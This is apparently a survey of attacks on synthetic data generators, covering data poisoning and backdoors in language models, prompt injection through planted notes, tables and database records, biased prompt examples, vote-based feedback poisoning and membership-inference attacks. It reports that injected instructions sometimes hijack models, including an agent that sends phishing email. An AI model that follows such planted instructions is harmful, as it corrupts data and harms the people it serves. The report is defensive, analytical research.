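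The main experiments used two small language models, but the effect also appeared in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. A patch in the corner of an image made the classifier misread 9.8 percent of digits from classes that the researchers had not poisoned. This rose to 60.5 percent after they added 9,000 clean images to the training data. A developer who trains a trial model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore wrongly declare the batch safe. The trial would need to use the same mixture of data as the final training run.

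### Rewriting the training data

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the records instead of deciding which ones to remove. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a method that first searches a trusted collection for examples similar to a suspicious record. The rewriting model receives those examples, the suspicious record, and an instruction to make the text safe. The developer then trains only on the rewritten text.

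They tested five backdoor attacks on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6 |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7 |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2 |
| Simple paraphrasing | 41.0 |
| CleanGen, which screens words as the trained model writes | 49.0 |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6 |

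Rewriting alone produced most of the reduction, and the trusted examples lowered the rate by roughly another 10 points. The remaining 30.7 percent is hard to interpret without a rate for unpoisoned models, because some of them would answer harmful requests anyway.

The trusted examples helped more against poison without triggers. Halloran and Bhatt trained the same models on 5,000 examples, 2 percent of which were malicious. The models' average rate of compliance with harmful test requests rose from 13 to 69 percent. Rewriting with safety instructions alone reduced it to 60 percent, and adding trusted examples reduced it to 31 percent. Even then, the largest model complied with 33 percent of the requests, compared with 2 percent before the attack.

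Halloran and Bhatt also prove that, under their assumptions, trusted examples make the rewritten text more likely to be harmless. The proof compares two ways of rewriting and doesn't give an upper limit on how much poison can remain.

In their tests, the method took little extra time and did little harm to model quality. Rewriting, training and testing together took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7, an increase of 38.5 percent, while CleanGen took 33.7 minutes. To measure the loss of quality, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean dataset and trained the four models on it. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same or improved for every model, and no individual score fell by more than 1.2 percentage points.

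Those benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They don't test whether the rewritten data still match the originals, which a synthetic data generator needs. A language model that rewrote the hospital's notes to resemble trusted ones might replace a rare diagnosis with a common one or remove an unusual side effect. The hospital would have to compare diagnoses, drugs and outcomes before and after rewriting.

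Rewriting is most useful against attacks that depend on exact wording. A faithful rewrite preserves meaning, so it also preserves well-written false claims, as Graf and colleagues' test on web pages showed.

### What differential privacy guarantees against poisoning

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, poisoned or not, so an attacker who controls one record can't change the probability of any output much.

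The guarantee for several records follows from the guarantee for one. Start with a clean dataset D₀ and change one record at a time until k records are poisoned. Each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by at most e^ε taken k times. If δ is zero,

P[A(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[A(D₀) ∈ S]

Let S be the set of synthetic tables in which a harmless drug appears to double readmissions, and suppose that clean data would produce such a table once in 1,000 runs. With ε = 1, the guarantee fades quickly:

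| Poisoned records (k) | Largest factor | Highest probability of the false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | No limit |

At seven poisoned records, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is of no use to the hospital. With ε = 0.1, it stays below 100 percent up to 69 records, but the noise has to be about ten times as strong. If δ is not zero, the allowance for failure also grows with the number of poisoned records, reaching about 86 times δ at five records with ε = 1.

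An attack can still fail when the bound is above 100 percent, because the noise might hide the poison. Comparing the size of the noise with the size of the poison's effect helps to check this. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 stays and the attacker changes 200 of them to create the false link, which shifts each cell of the drug-and-readmission table by 100 patients. A generator that used its whole privacy budget of ε = 1 on this table, with standard Laplace noise, would typically be wrong by about 3 patients per cell, so the false link would remain clearly visible.

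If the generator split the privacy budget equally among all 105 pairs of columns, the typical error would be about 300 patients per cell. That error would hide the false link, but also any real association of the same size. Differential privacy preserves facts about groups, and the generator treats a planted association as one of them.

DP-SGD has the same weakness. It caps each record's influence, but 100 poisoned records that push the model in the same direction can together have up to 100 times the influence of one.

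The protection also depends on what the developer counts as one record. If the guarantee covers one hospital stay, a fake patient with 20 stays has k = 20. If it covers everything about one patient, k is 1. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress the importance of choosing this unit and limiting how much data each user contributes. They discuss both as ways to protect privacy, but a guarantee that covers the whole patient also limits the influence of a single fake patient.

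An attacker who can create many patients or accounts can still get around that limit. In Hsu and colleagues' attack on location data, fake accounts made up a fifth of all users, far beyond the point where the bound is useful.

### Trusted data and records of origin

A hidden preference that is invisible in one answer may become visible in an average of thousands. Jürß and Liò tested this on fully poisoned datasets made with Draganov and colleagues' method. They used a language tool to turn each answer a into a list of numbers φ(a) that represents its meaning, then subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer a′ to the same question. Averaging over all n questions gives the dataset's signature:

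Φ = (1/n) · Σ [ φ(a) − φ(a′) ]

They compared the signature with a large vocabulary of possible subjects and checked whether any of the 20 closest terms was related to the hidden subject.

When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the poisoned data, the method found a related term for 97 percent of the hidden subjects and wrongly matched unrelated subjects in 7 percent of cases. The correlation between its matches and the truth was 0.83. With clean answers from other models, it found a related term for only 57 percent, and the correlation fell to 0.46. The method often identified the broad category rather than the exact subject, and it couldn't show whether the data favoured or opposed the subject.

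Averaging works because random differences between answers cancel out while a consistent bias remains. Suppose answers typically vary by 1 unit and the bias shifts each by 0.05. The average of 10,000 answers has a random error of 0.01, so the shift is five times the error. If only 5 percent of the answers were poisoned, the average shift would be 0.0025, and a tester would need 400 times as many answers to detect it as clearly. Jürß and Liò did not test partly poisoned data.

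For the hospital, the equivalent of a clean model is a sample of real stays that the attacker couldn't have altered. Staff could draw it from a backup older than the attack or check it by hand against independent records. It must include enough patients in the groups that matter. A sample of 1,000 stays would include about 100 patients on a drug that a tenth of patients take, but only about 10 on a drug that one in a hundred takes. With 10 patients, a 15 percent readmission rate means one or two returns and a 25 percent rate means two or three, so the sample couldn't reliably distinguish the two rates.

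Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, who changed it and which model wrote it, if any. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining them with checks on whole datasets and on finished models. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tracking the origin and use of private synthetic data, mainly for compliance and reproducibility, but such records would also help against poisoning. A developer who discovered one bad supplier could remove everything that supplier contributed and retrain. A record of which model wrote each answer would also let the developer run the more accurate version of Jürß and Liò's test.

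The hospital would have to create these records when the data arrive and keep them where data suppliers can't edit them. The records could show that a particular clerk entered a diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis was true. Developers should also keep labels of origin out of the training text. *Homeopathic Learning* warns that a template or tag unique to one source could act as a trigger, and suggests removing or standardising such features before mixing data, though its researchers have not yet tested this.

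## How can malicious inputs hijack a generator at the time of use?

A generator trained on clean data can still produce corrupted records if an attacker controls part of its input at the time of use. A language model that writes synthetic records usually receives a task description, some real records to imitate and perhaps a customer's request. Some systems also query a database or retrain on customers' feedback. An attacker can exploit any of these inputs without planting a backdoor in the model.

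The evidence is strongest for biased examples, which researchers have tested on generators of synthetic tables.

| Route | Where researchers have measured or shown it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in source records or requests | Similar systems | Separating instructions from data |
| Biased examples | Synthetic data generators | Taking examples from trusted records |
| Database queries and code | A similar system, without success rates | Least privilege |
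| Feedback used for retraining | Chat models | Reviewing and limiting the retraining data |

### How one record can affect a whole batch

Suppose the hospital's provider uses a language model that reads five doctors' notes at a time and writes 20 synthetic ones. An attacker adds a sentence to one real note, telling the model to describe every patient on a certain drug as readmitted. The provider's software pastes the five notes into the prompt below its own instructions, so the model may follow the attacker's sentence when writing all 20 synthetic notes.

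A person checking the original file might not see the malicious sentence. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) mentions white text on a white background as one way to hide it. According to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), software that extracts text from a document discards the layout and font information that could have shown the text was hidden.

If a share p of the source records contains the instruction, and each prompt includes m records chosen at random, the share of prompts with at least one planted record is

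1 − (1 − p)^m

An attacker's planted instruction gets into a larger share of prompts when each prompt contains more notes. If 1 percent of the notes are planted, the instruction appears in 4.9 percent of prompts with five notes and 55 percent of prompts with 80. A single planted note among 10,000 would appear in only about one five-note prompt in 2,000, unless the provider reused the same notes for every batch.

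Some generator designs could also carry a malicious instruction from one prompt to the next. A prompt template published with *MetaSynth* (2025), a system for generating varied documents, includes five random source documents and every document generated so far. The paper doesn't cover attacks, but if the model copied a planted instruction into one synthetic document, this template would include it in the prompt for the next one.

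Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, combined five questions in one prompt, as companies do to save money, and added a hostile instruction to one question to measure how easily it spread to the others. Some instructions were to add content, such as a link, to every answer, and others were to change the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers affected with no defence, with a warning to treat each question separately, and with that warning when the attacker also told the model to ignore such warnings.

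| Model | No defence | Warning | Warning, with counter-instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 46.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller test) | 96.8 | 85.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8 | 55.4 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 |

These models are old, and their results differ too much to predict how a current model would behave. A warning in the prompt can work very well on one model and fail on another. Doubling the batch to ten questions hardly weakened the attack. GPT-4o's rate fell to 30.9 percent when the attacker asked for offensive statements instead of harmless-looking additions, so a dull instruction about readmissions would probably be more dangerous than an obviously abusive one.

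Yue and Yao also trained a simple classifier to detect attacked batches from the model's internal activity. For Qwen, it was 92 percent accurate on types of instruction that were not in its training data. False alarms would do little harm, because the provider can process the flagged records one at a time. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of an online service don't have.

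### Tables and structured records

Prompt injection can work through tabular data. In *StruPhantom*, Feng and Pan (2025) attacked language-model agents that analyse table files. In their scenario, an attacker uploads a dataset with hidden instructions to a free data-sharing site, and a victim downloads it and gives it to an agent. In one test scenario with two commercial agents, hand-written instructions succeeded in 62.5 percent of trials, while instructions refined by an automated search against an imitation agent succeeded in 92.0 percent. The attacker didn't need access to the target models' internals. However, the agents were answering questions about tables, not generating new rows.

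*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five language models on a task closer to synthetic data generation, turning source documents into structured records such as safety summaries, maintenance orders and customs forms. The attacks tried to override the task, leave out information, falsify it, break the required format or leak data. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1 percent succeeded. Instructions inside the source document succeeded in 57.0 percent of attempts, compared with 73.2 percent for those added to the end of the prompt.

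The three small open models followed 84 to 90 percent of the hostile instructions, while GPT-4o followed 55.8 percent and a Claude Sonnet model followed 10.7 percent. (The paper gives two different version numbers for the Claude model.) Claude was less resistant to falsification, which succeeded in 45 percent of attempts on it and in every attempt on GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact looks like normal editing, whereas a request to ignore earlier instructions looks suspicious.

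They measured success by searching the output for signs of the attack and did not check whether the models' normal output was correct. Some of the apparent omissions could therefore be ordinary mistakes. This is less of a concern for falsified values, which a model would be unlikely to produce by chance.

In the experiments, the prompt included an output schema, a formal description of the fields a record may contain. The schema prohibited extra fields, but attacks on the format still succeeded in 61 to 71 percent of attempts, depending on the task. A separate program that rejects invalid records would stop most of these attacks, but it would not stop falsification, because a false readmission value fits the schema as well as a true one. Watson and colleagues recommend checking the output against several independent sources. But a synthetic patient has no original record, so the hospital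 would have to compare the whole batch's statistics with trusted data.

Developers who take source documents from the web are already likely to encounter hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed instructions aimed at language models on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Extracting only the visible text would remove those, but not instructions made invisible by formatting.

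*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) raises the same concern about generators that turn documents into questions and answers for training other models. It tests another control, cleaning each passage before the generator reads it.

### Biased examples

An attacker can also change a generator's output by altering the examples in its prompt, without adding any instructions. Language models learn from such examples, a process called in-context learning, and some generators use it to expand a few dozen real rows into thousands of synthetic ones. Separating instructions from data offers no protection against this attack, because the provider wants the model to imitate the examples.

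Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe the output as a mixture:

D_G ≈ (1 − α) · D_0 + α · Φ(D_P)

D_G is the distribution of the generated rows, D_0 is the distribution the model would generate without examples, and D_P is the distribution of the examples. Φ represents any distortion as the model imitates the examples, and α is the strength of their influence. Suppose 15 percent of patients on a drug would be readmitted in the data the model generates without examples, but 45 percent of such patients in the examples are readmitted. If α is 0.8 and there is no distortion, the readmission rate for these patients in the synthetic data will be 0.2 · 15 + 0.8 · 45, or 39 percent.

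Recasens and colleagues varied the share of examples from a chosen group, rather than estimating α directly, and found that the group's share of the output rose roughly linearly with its share of the examples. The effect grew stronger with more examples in all four models they tested. More examples normally make synthetic data more realistic, so the provider can't reduce this risk by using fewer without losing quality.

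For the attack, the researchers assumed that several users contribute examples to a shared generator and that one of them is malicious. Each prompt contained 80 examples, and the attacker controlled 30 or 60 percent of them. The planted rows had ordinary values but linked a chosen group to a chosen outcome. In Compas, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the planted rows described African-American defendants who reoffended. Each model generated 5,000 rows, which the researchers used to train a random forest.

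The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between African-American defendants and others, first in the synthetic data's reoffending rate and then in the random forest's predictions for real people.

| Model | Data, no attack | Data, 30% | Data, 60% | Predictions, no attack | Predictions, 30% | Predictions, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 13 | 25 | 33 | 12 | 32 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 38 | 43 | 5 | 27 | 35 |
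| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 | 25 | 41 | 23 | 27 | 43 |
| Qwen 70B | 51 | 72 | 85 | 34 | 43 | 57 |

A random forest trained on real data had a gap of 13 points. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.03 under attack, so a tester who looked only at this score would have missed the bias.

The paper describes the attacker as controlling a small number of examples. Thirty percent is a large share of the prompt, but that is only 24 rows, which a single contributor could easily supply. The attack still worked when the prompt did not tell the model to copy the examples' structure.

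The effect on later classifiers is less certain than the effect on the synthetic data. For Granite, the paper reports conflicting results with the same random forest, dataset and number of examples. When the attacker controls 60 percent of the examples, the gap rises from 12 to 29 points in the main results but falls from 52 to 41 in a second table. The paper does not explain the difference.

An attack can also make a dataset look fairer. Without an attack, the diabetes rate in Qwen's synthetic data was 70 points higher among older patients than among young ones. Planting young patients with diabetes reduced the gap to 20 points, which would have looked like an improvement under a check that flagged only large gaps between groups. In another experiment, Recasens and colleagues raised incomes for Black women and white men while lowering them for white women and Black men. Granite reproduced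 the pattern, which a check of race or sex alone could miss.

### Can a provider repair the examples?

With only 80 examples, an attack is hard to distinguish from chance. In 95 percent of random clean samples from Compas, the gap between the groups fell between 35 points in one direction and 11 in the other. The attacked prompts had gaps of 36 and 40 points, only just outside that range.

When planted rows made up 60 percent of the prompt, an outlier filter removed 77 to 100 percent of them, depending on the dataset, but also 44 to 53 percent of the clean rows. For Compas, this would leave about 17 of the original 80 examples. In the income dataset, the gap between groups in the remaining examples was larger than before. The filter also had to learn from real data, and a provider with plenty of trustworthy real data would have less need for this kind of generator.

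Recasens and colleagues then removed examples one at a time until the gap within the prompt nearly disappeared. With 30 percent of the Compas examples planted, this reduced the gap in the classifier's predictions from 32 to 12 points for Granite, from 27 to 14 for Mixtral and from 43 to 36 for Qwen. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced Granite's gap to 16 points, so most of Granite's improvement may have come from using fewer examples.

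Telling the model to balance the outcomes worked best for Qwen, reducing its gap to 5 points, but the F1 score fell from about 0.56 to 0.39.

Balancing can also erase real differences between groups. It is safer to take the examples from records the attacker could not have edited.

### Database queries and code

Test-data tools posed a related risk long before language models. Microsoft's *Security of Data Generators* describes an older tool that fills test databases with artificial rows and lets developers share their settings in a file called a data generation plan. A plan could include a SQL query that ran whenever someone used the plan. Anyone who supplied a plan could therefore run arbitrary database commands on a colleague's system.

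Developers could also write custom generators, which could contain any code and ran with the user's permissions. A malicious generator could reveal the database connection details it had access to. The installers were riskier because they ran with higher privileges. Microsoft advised users to accept such files only from trusted sources. Its warning describes what the design allowed rather than a measured attack, and the advice offers little protection if a trusted colleague's account is compromised.

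A language model with database access gives attackers a new entry point, because it can turn ordinary text into a query. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, describes a test agent called Pandora that classifies a user's question, writes an SQL query, runs it and summarises the result.

Park found weaknesses at both ends of this process. At the start, a user could get the model to query restricted tables despite instructions not to. At the end, hostile text already stored in the database, such as in a customer's feedback, could control the summary. In Park's example, an employee asks about a customer's purchases, and the agent reads the planted text and sends a phishing email to colleagues. A hospital generator that fetched its own source records could be vulnerable in the same way. Park shows that these attacks are possible but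 gives no success rates.

The most dependable control is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. If the generator's database account can only read one table, the database will block other requests even when an attacker has manipulated the model. The generator also shouldn't be able to send email. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security community, warns that injection can bypass restrictions written only in the model's instructions. Park also recommends strict access controls, cleaning inputs and checking users' intent, but does not measure how much any of these helps.

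Least privilege limits what the attacker can reach, but a note planted in the one permitted table could still corrupt the synthetic records. Those records could also contain database commands or web code, so any program that loads them should treat them as untrusted text.

### When feedback becomes training data

Most of these attacks end when the provider removes the hostile input. But if the provider retrains the generator on queries or feedback, the damage can become permanent. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts hostile text stored in a database with poison encoded in a model's parameters, which is spread out and harder to find and remove.

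Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user can poison a chat model using only prompts and votes. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a positive vote whenever it chooses the false one. The random choice makes the model write the false statement often enough for the attacker to vote for it, but not so often that training has little left to change.

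The main experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 feedback examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The researchers tested the model with questions that offered one true and one false answer. On questions about a made-up animal, the share of false answers rose from 5 to 65 percent in the most effective version of the attack. On questions about false financial news, it rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not fall meaningfully.

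Ordinary feedback did not dilute the attack much. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led to 73 percent false answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback is about something else and doesn't counteract them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False claims about the animal and the news did not appear even when 40 percent of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, they appeared in 16 percent of answers. Insecure code was easier to spread, appearing in 60 percent of the model's solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact.

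The attack's effect also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, another common method, the effect was only 11 percent on the two-answer questions and 5 percent on open ones. This is far smaller than in the main results, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable.

Real systems learn from users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with "love" reactions from Meta's chatbot, without major filtering and with adversarial examples left in. About 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received one, so an attacker who reacted to every message would react about a thousand times as often as the average user. Meta's system used separate measures of helpfulness and safety, which might limit the damage. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised the model for answers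 that broke its safety rules.

These demonstrations involve chat models, and it has been argued but not yet demonstrated that the attack extends to synthetic data generators. A customer of a table generator might ask for patients on a certain drug, approve the rows in which the patients return and reject the others. If the provider retrained on those votes, the generator could learn a false link between the drug and return visits. None of the requests would look hostile, whereas the prompts in Hillel and colleagues' experiments spelled out the false statement, so a reviewer could spot them more easily.

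A provider can review new feedback before training on it, keep a copy of the previous model, and compare important associations before and after retraining. Automatically rewriting the feedback might help, but Halloran and Bhatt tested their rewriting method on poisoned training text, not on votes. Limiting votes per account would also make the attack harder, though not by much if accounts are cheap. With a limit of five votes each, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 poisoned examples. Those accounts would cost between 60 cents and 6 dollars at the prices Hsu and colleagues quote for fake accounts.

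## What can an attacker learn about the real data from queries or outputs?

An attacker may want to learn about the hospital's patients rather than corrupt the synthetic table. Membership inference shows only whether a person's record was in the training data, but that alone can be sensitive. If the training data covers only a cancer ward, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in it also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

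In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a record, such as a patient's age and dates of stay, and infers the rest from the synthetic data. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite attacks that predicted unknown attributes with up to 95 percent probability. But a correct guess isn't always a leak. If nine in ten patients on a certain drug have diabetes, a good synthetic table will show it, and a reader could guess the diagnosis of someone who takes the drug but was never in the hospital. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore count as a leak only what the attacker learns because the person's record was in the training data.

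In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers whole records. A generator may have memorised some of them, so an attacker can draw many samples and look for rows that recur. An attacker can also work backwards from accurate statistics. If these show that a ward had one patient over 90 and that patients over 90 stayed 12 days on average, the attacker learns that this patient stayed 12 days.

### What more access adds

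An attacker who has only the released table usually also needs a reference table of similar people, perhaps from a public dataset. The DOMIAS attack estimates how common records like the target's are in each table, then divides the estimate for the synthetic table by the estimate for the reference table. *MIA-EPT* (2025) reports measurable leakage from diffusion models for tables, also using only their synthetic output.

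An attacker who knows the generator's design can build imitations of it, called shadow models. *Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2020) describes how the attacker trains some shadow models with the target's record and some without it, generates synthetic tables from each, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups. The attacker then runs the classifier on the released synthetic table to predict whether the target's record was in the real data. Testing 1,000 people with 100 shadow models each, plus 100 trained without any of them, requires training 100,100 generators. At an hour each, that would take one machine more than 11 years.

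Knowing a generator's design can also reduce the computation an attack needs. Cormode and colleagues describe one such attack, MAMA-MIA, which checks how common the target's values are in the marginals a statistical generator selects. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (2024) extends membership inference to sets of records, such as those of one household.

An attacker with query access can draw as many samples as their query limit allows. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) draw a large number of samples, group them into clusters and take the most central record of each. They count the attack as successful when one of these central records lies close to any real record. This is weak evidence of membership in the training data, because a generator that had learned only general facts about the population would also produce records close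 to those of typical patients. A fair test would compare the central records' distances to training records with their distances to real records held out of training.

An attacker with the model's parameters can measure directly how well the model predicts a given record. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) compares this with attacks that use only the synthetic text. The researchers planted canaries, which are known records added to test for leaks. The fine-tuned language model memorised them well, but only part of that information reached the synthetic text. The text-only attacks still did significantly better than chance, and the best one measured how well the word sequences in the synthetic text predicted each canary. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports strong membership inference and significant reconstruction from synthetic text alone.

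### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 1,000 people whose records were in the training data (members) and 1,000 whose records were not.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 550 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 450 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Flagged people who are members | 55% | 100% |

Both attacks are right about 1,100 of the 2,000 people. Attack A is barely better than guessing for anyone, while attack B exposes 100 people with near certainty. The difference is even larger in a realistic search. If only 1 in 100 candidates was a patient, about 1 percent of the people flagged by attack A would be patients.

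Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack flags) at a fixed, low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). Attack B has a true-positive rate of 10 percent at a false-positive rate of zero. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Like accuracy, it is an average, so it can hide a few badly exposed people.

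### Gen-LRA step by step

*Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* presents the Generative Likelihood Ratio Attack (Gen-LRA), which needs only the released table and a reference table. The target could be, for example, a 93-year-old woman with a rare blood disorder.

1. The attacker estimates from the reference table how densely real people are spread around any possible record s. Call this density p_R(s).
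2. The attacker adds the woman's record x to the reference table and estimates the density again, which gives p_R+x(s).
3. The attacker finds the k synthetic records most similar to hers. The default is k = 10.
4. The attacker adds up the change in the logarithm of the density at those k records:

score(x) = Σ [ log p_R+x(s) − log p_R(s) ]

A score above zero means the nearby synthetic records are easier to explain if her record is included, which suggests the generator learned from it.

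The density estimate places a small bell curve K on each of the m reference records and averages them. Adding her record therefore gives

p_R+x(s) = [ m · p_R(s) + K(s − x) ] / (m + 1)

Suppose there are 999 reference records. Three of the ten synthetic neighbours are so close to her that her bell curve is 50 times as high there as the reference density, and the other seven are so far away that her curve adds almost nothing. Each close neighbour adds log(1,049/1,000), or 0.048, and each distant one subtracts 0.001, for a total of about 0.14. The attack is strongest where synthetic records cluster around someone unusual. For a 60-year-old with a common diagnosis, the reference density would already be high, so equally close neighbours would add much less.

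The researchers tested Gen-LRA and eight other attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets that nine types of generator made from 35 real tables. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6 percent of the datasets, and the next best attack did on 16.0 percent. The next table shows average results for the 100 runs with the most leakage on each measure. "Distance" scores a person by how close the nearest synthetic record is, and "adjusted distance" also uses the nearest reference record.

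| Attack | AUC | True positives at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 0.589 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Distance | 0.579 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Adjusted distance | 0.570 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 17.1% |
| DOMIAS | 0.546 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 14.0% |

Gen-LRA's lead in AUC is tiny, but it found considerably more members without a false positive. A rate of 5.1 percent means about 51 people exposed per 1,000. A real attacker might not do as well, because setting a threshold that gives no false positives requires knowing who the members are. Most people in these datasets were hard to identify even in the runs that leaked the most.

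Gen-LRA was not the best attack on about 60 percent of the datasets. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward and Wang, 2025) also found that no single attack was always best, and that combining several was more reliable. Gen-LRA's density estimate works poorly for tables with very many columns. Gen-LRA also treats each row separately, whereas a hospital may keep one patient's admissions, prescriptions and test results in linked tables. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) shows that attacks on one table at a time systematically underestimate what linked tables reveal about a person.

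### Why distance to the closest record is a weak test

Many companies check privacy by measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record. They do the same for a holdout set of real records not used in training. The synthetic table passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as the holdout's. Two related tests count exact copies and compare the closest record with the second closest. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely only on such tests to demonstrate privacy.

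Ganev and De Cristofaro give examples of synthetic tables that expose real people's records but pass all three tests. One is an exact copy of the holdout set, which passes because its distances to the training data are the same as the holdout's. Another contains slightly altered copies of three unusual training records and 70 copies of a single point in the middle of the data. The three altered records make up 4 percent of the table, so a test that uses the 5th percentile distance doesn't detect them.

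The scores can leak information because the vendor computes them from the real data. An attacker who can request scores for different tables could add a target's record to one table and see whether the number of exact copies rises. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that attackers have used such scores to reconstruct training records.

The Gen-LRA researchers also simulated generators that memorise records to a known degree. When the synthetic records were near-copies, the distance attack and Gen-LRA both reached an AUC of about 0.69. When the copies were more scattered, the distance attack performed far worse, but Gen-LRA still found members. When the scatter was greatest, every attack failed. A generator can therefore pass a distance check even if it has approximately memorised its training data.

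### When language models repeat digits

A language model that writes table rows as text may reproduce a string of digits from a real row. Two rows can share a long string of digits and still be far apart numerically. For example, 17.52 and 917.52 differ by only one character but are 900 apart.

In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called LevAtt to find these repetitions. It writes each row as text and calculates the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the target's row into a synthetic one. A very small number suggests that the target was in the training data. LevAtt doesn't need a reference table.

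The first tests covered three models that generate rows from examples in the prompt. Only TabPFN was trained on tables. Each model was run 315 times across 35 datasets, with 32, 64 or 128 real rows as examples.

| Model | AUC, all runs | AUC, 20 leakiest runs | True positives at 0% false positives, 20 leakiest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
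| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

In some TabPFN runs, LevAtt identified every example without error, while attacks that treated the rows as numbers did no better than chance. Leakage was worse with fewer examples, which is when people usually choose this kind of generator.

Leakage was generally lower for models fine-tuned on a whole table. RealTabFormer had the highest average AUC, 0.65, even though its training includes a safeguard based on the distance to the closest record. The other fine-tuned language models without differential privacy averaged 0.53 to 0.56. LevAtt detected no leakage in the output of CTGAN or TVAE, which don't generate rows as text.

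Ward and colleagues conclude that leakage grows with model size, but their evidence is thin. They estimate that TabPFN is smaller than GPT-4o-mini, yet TabPFN leaked more. Among the fine-tuned models, the one with 7 billion parameters leaked slightly less than those with 1 and 3 billion.

Digit Modifier, one of two proposed fixes, randomly changes digits in the finished table. It reduced the leakage but badly distorted the data. The other, Tendency-based Logit Processor, somewhat raises the probability of less likely digits while the model is generating the table. On two datasets generated by RealTabFormer, it reduced the AUC from as much as 0.79 to about 0.55 with almost no loss of fidelity by one measure.

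That result is promising, but it partly follows from the test's design, because the researchers strengthened the fix until LevAtt's success fell below a chosen limit. They did not test an attacker who knew about the fix. The fix also requires access to the model's logits, which a customer of a closed model may not have.

### Why the model matters as well as the table

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that anyone who claims synthetic data are anonymous should assess the model that generated them, not just one released table. The model learned from personal data, nobody knows exactly how much of that data it retained, and it can produce any number of further tables.

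Suppose a generator reproduces one patient's record once in every million rows. A table of 50,000 rows has about a 5 percent chance of containing it, so a test of that table would probably find nothing. A customer who draws 10 million rows will almost certainly receive it, though the customer still has to recognise it. Ward and colleagues found a similar pattern with RealTabFormer, where LevAtt's AUC rose steadily with the amount of synthetic data, by as much as 0.2 when they released ten times as many rows as the training data contained.

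The Gen-LRA paper objects that an attack that needs the model overstates the risk if the hospital publishes one table and keeps the model secret. The objection is fair for a single table, but it assumes that the hospital never releases another one and that nobody obtains the model. It doesn't apply to a company that sells access to its generator.

### Planting records to expose other people

An attacker who can add training records can make someone else's record easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) introduced this combination of poisoning and querying, and explains it with a simple classifier that predicts an outcome by majority vote among the most similar training records.

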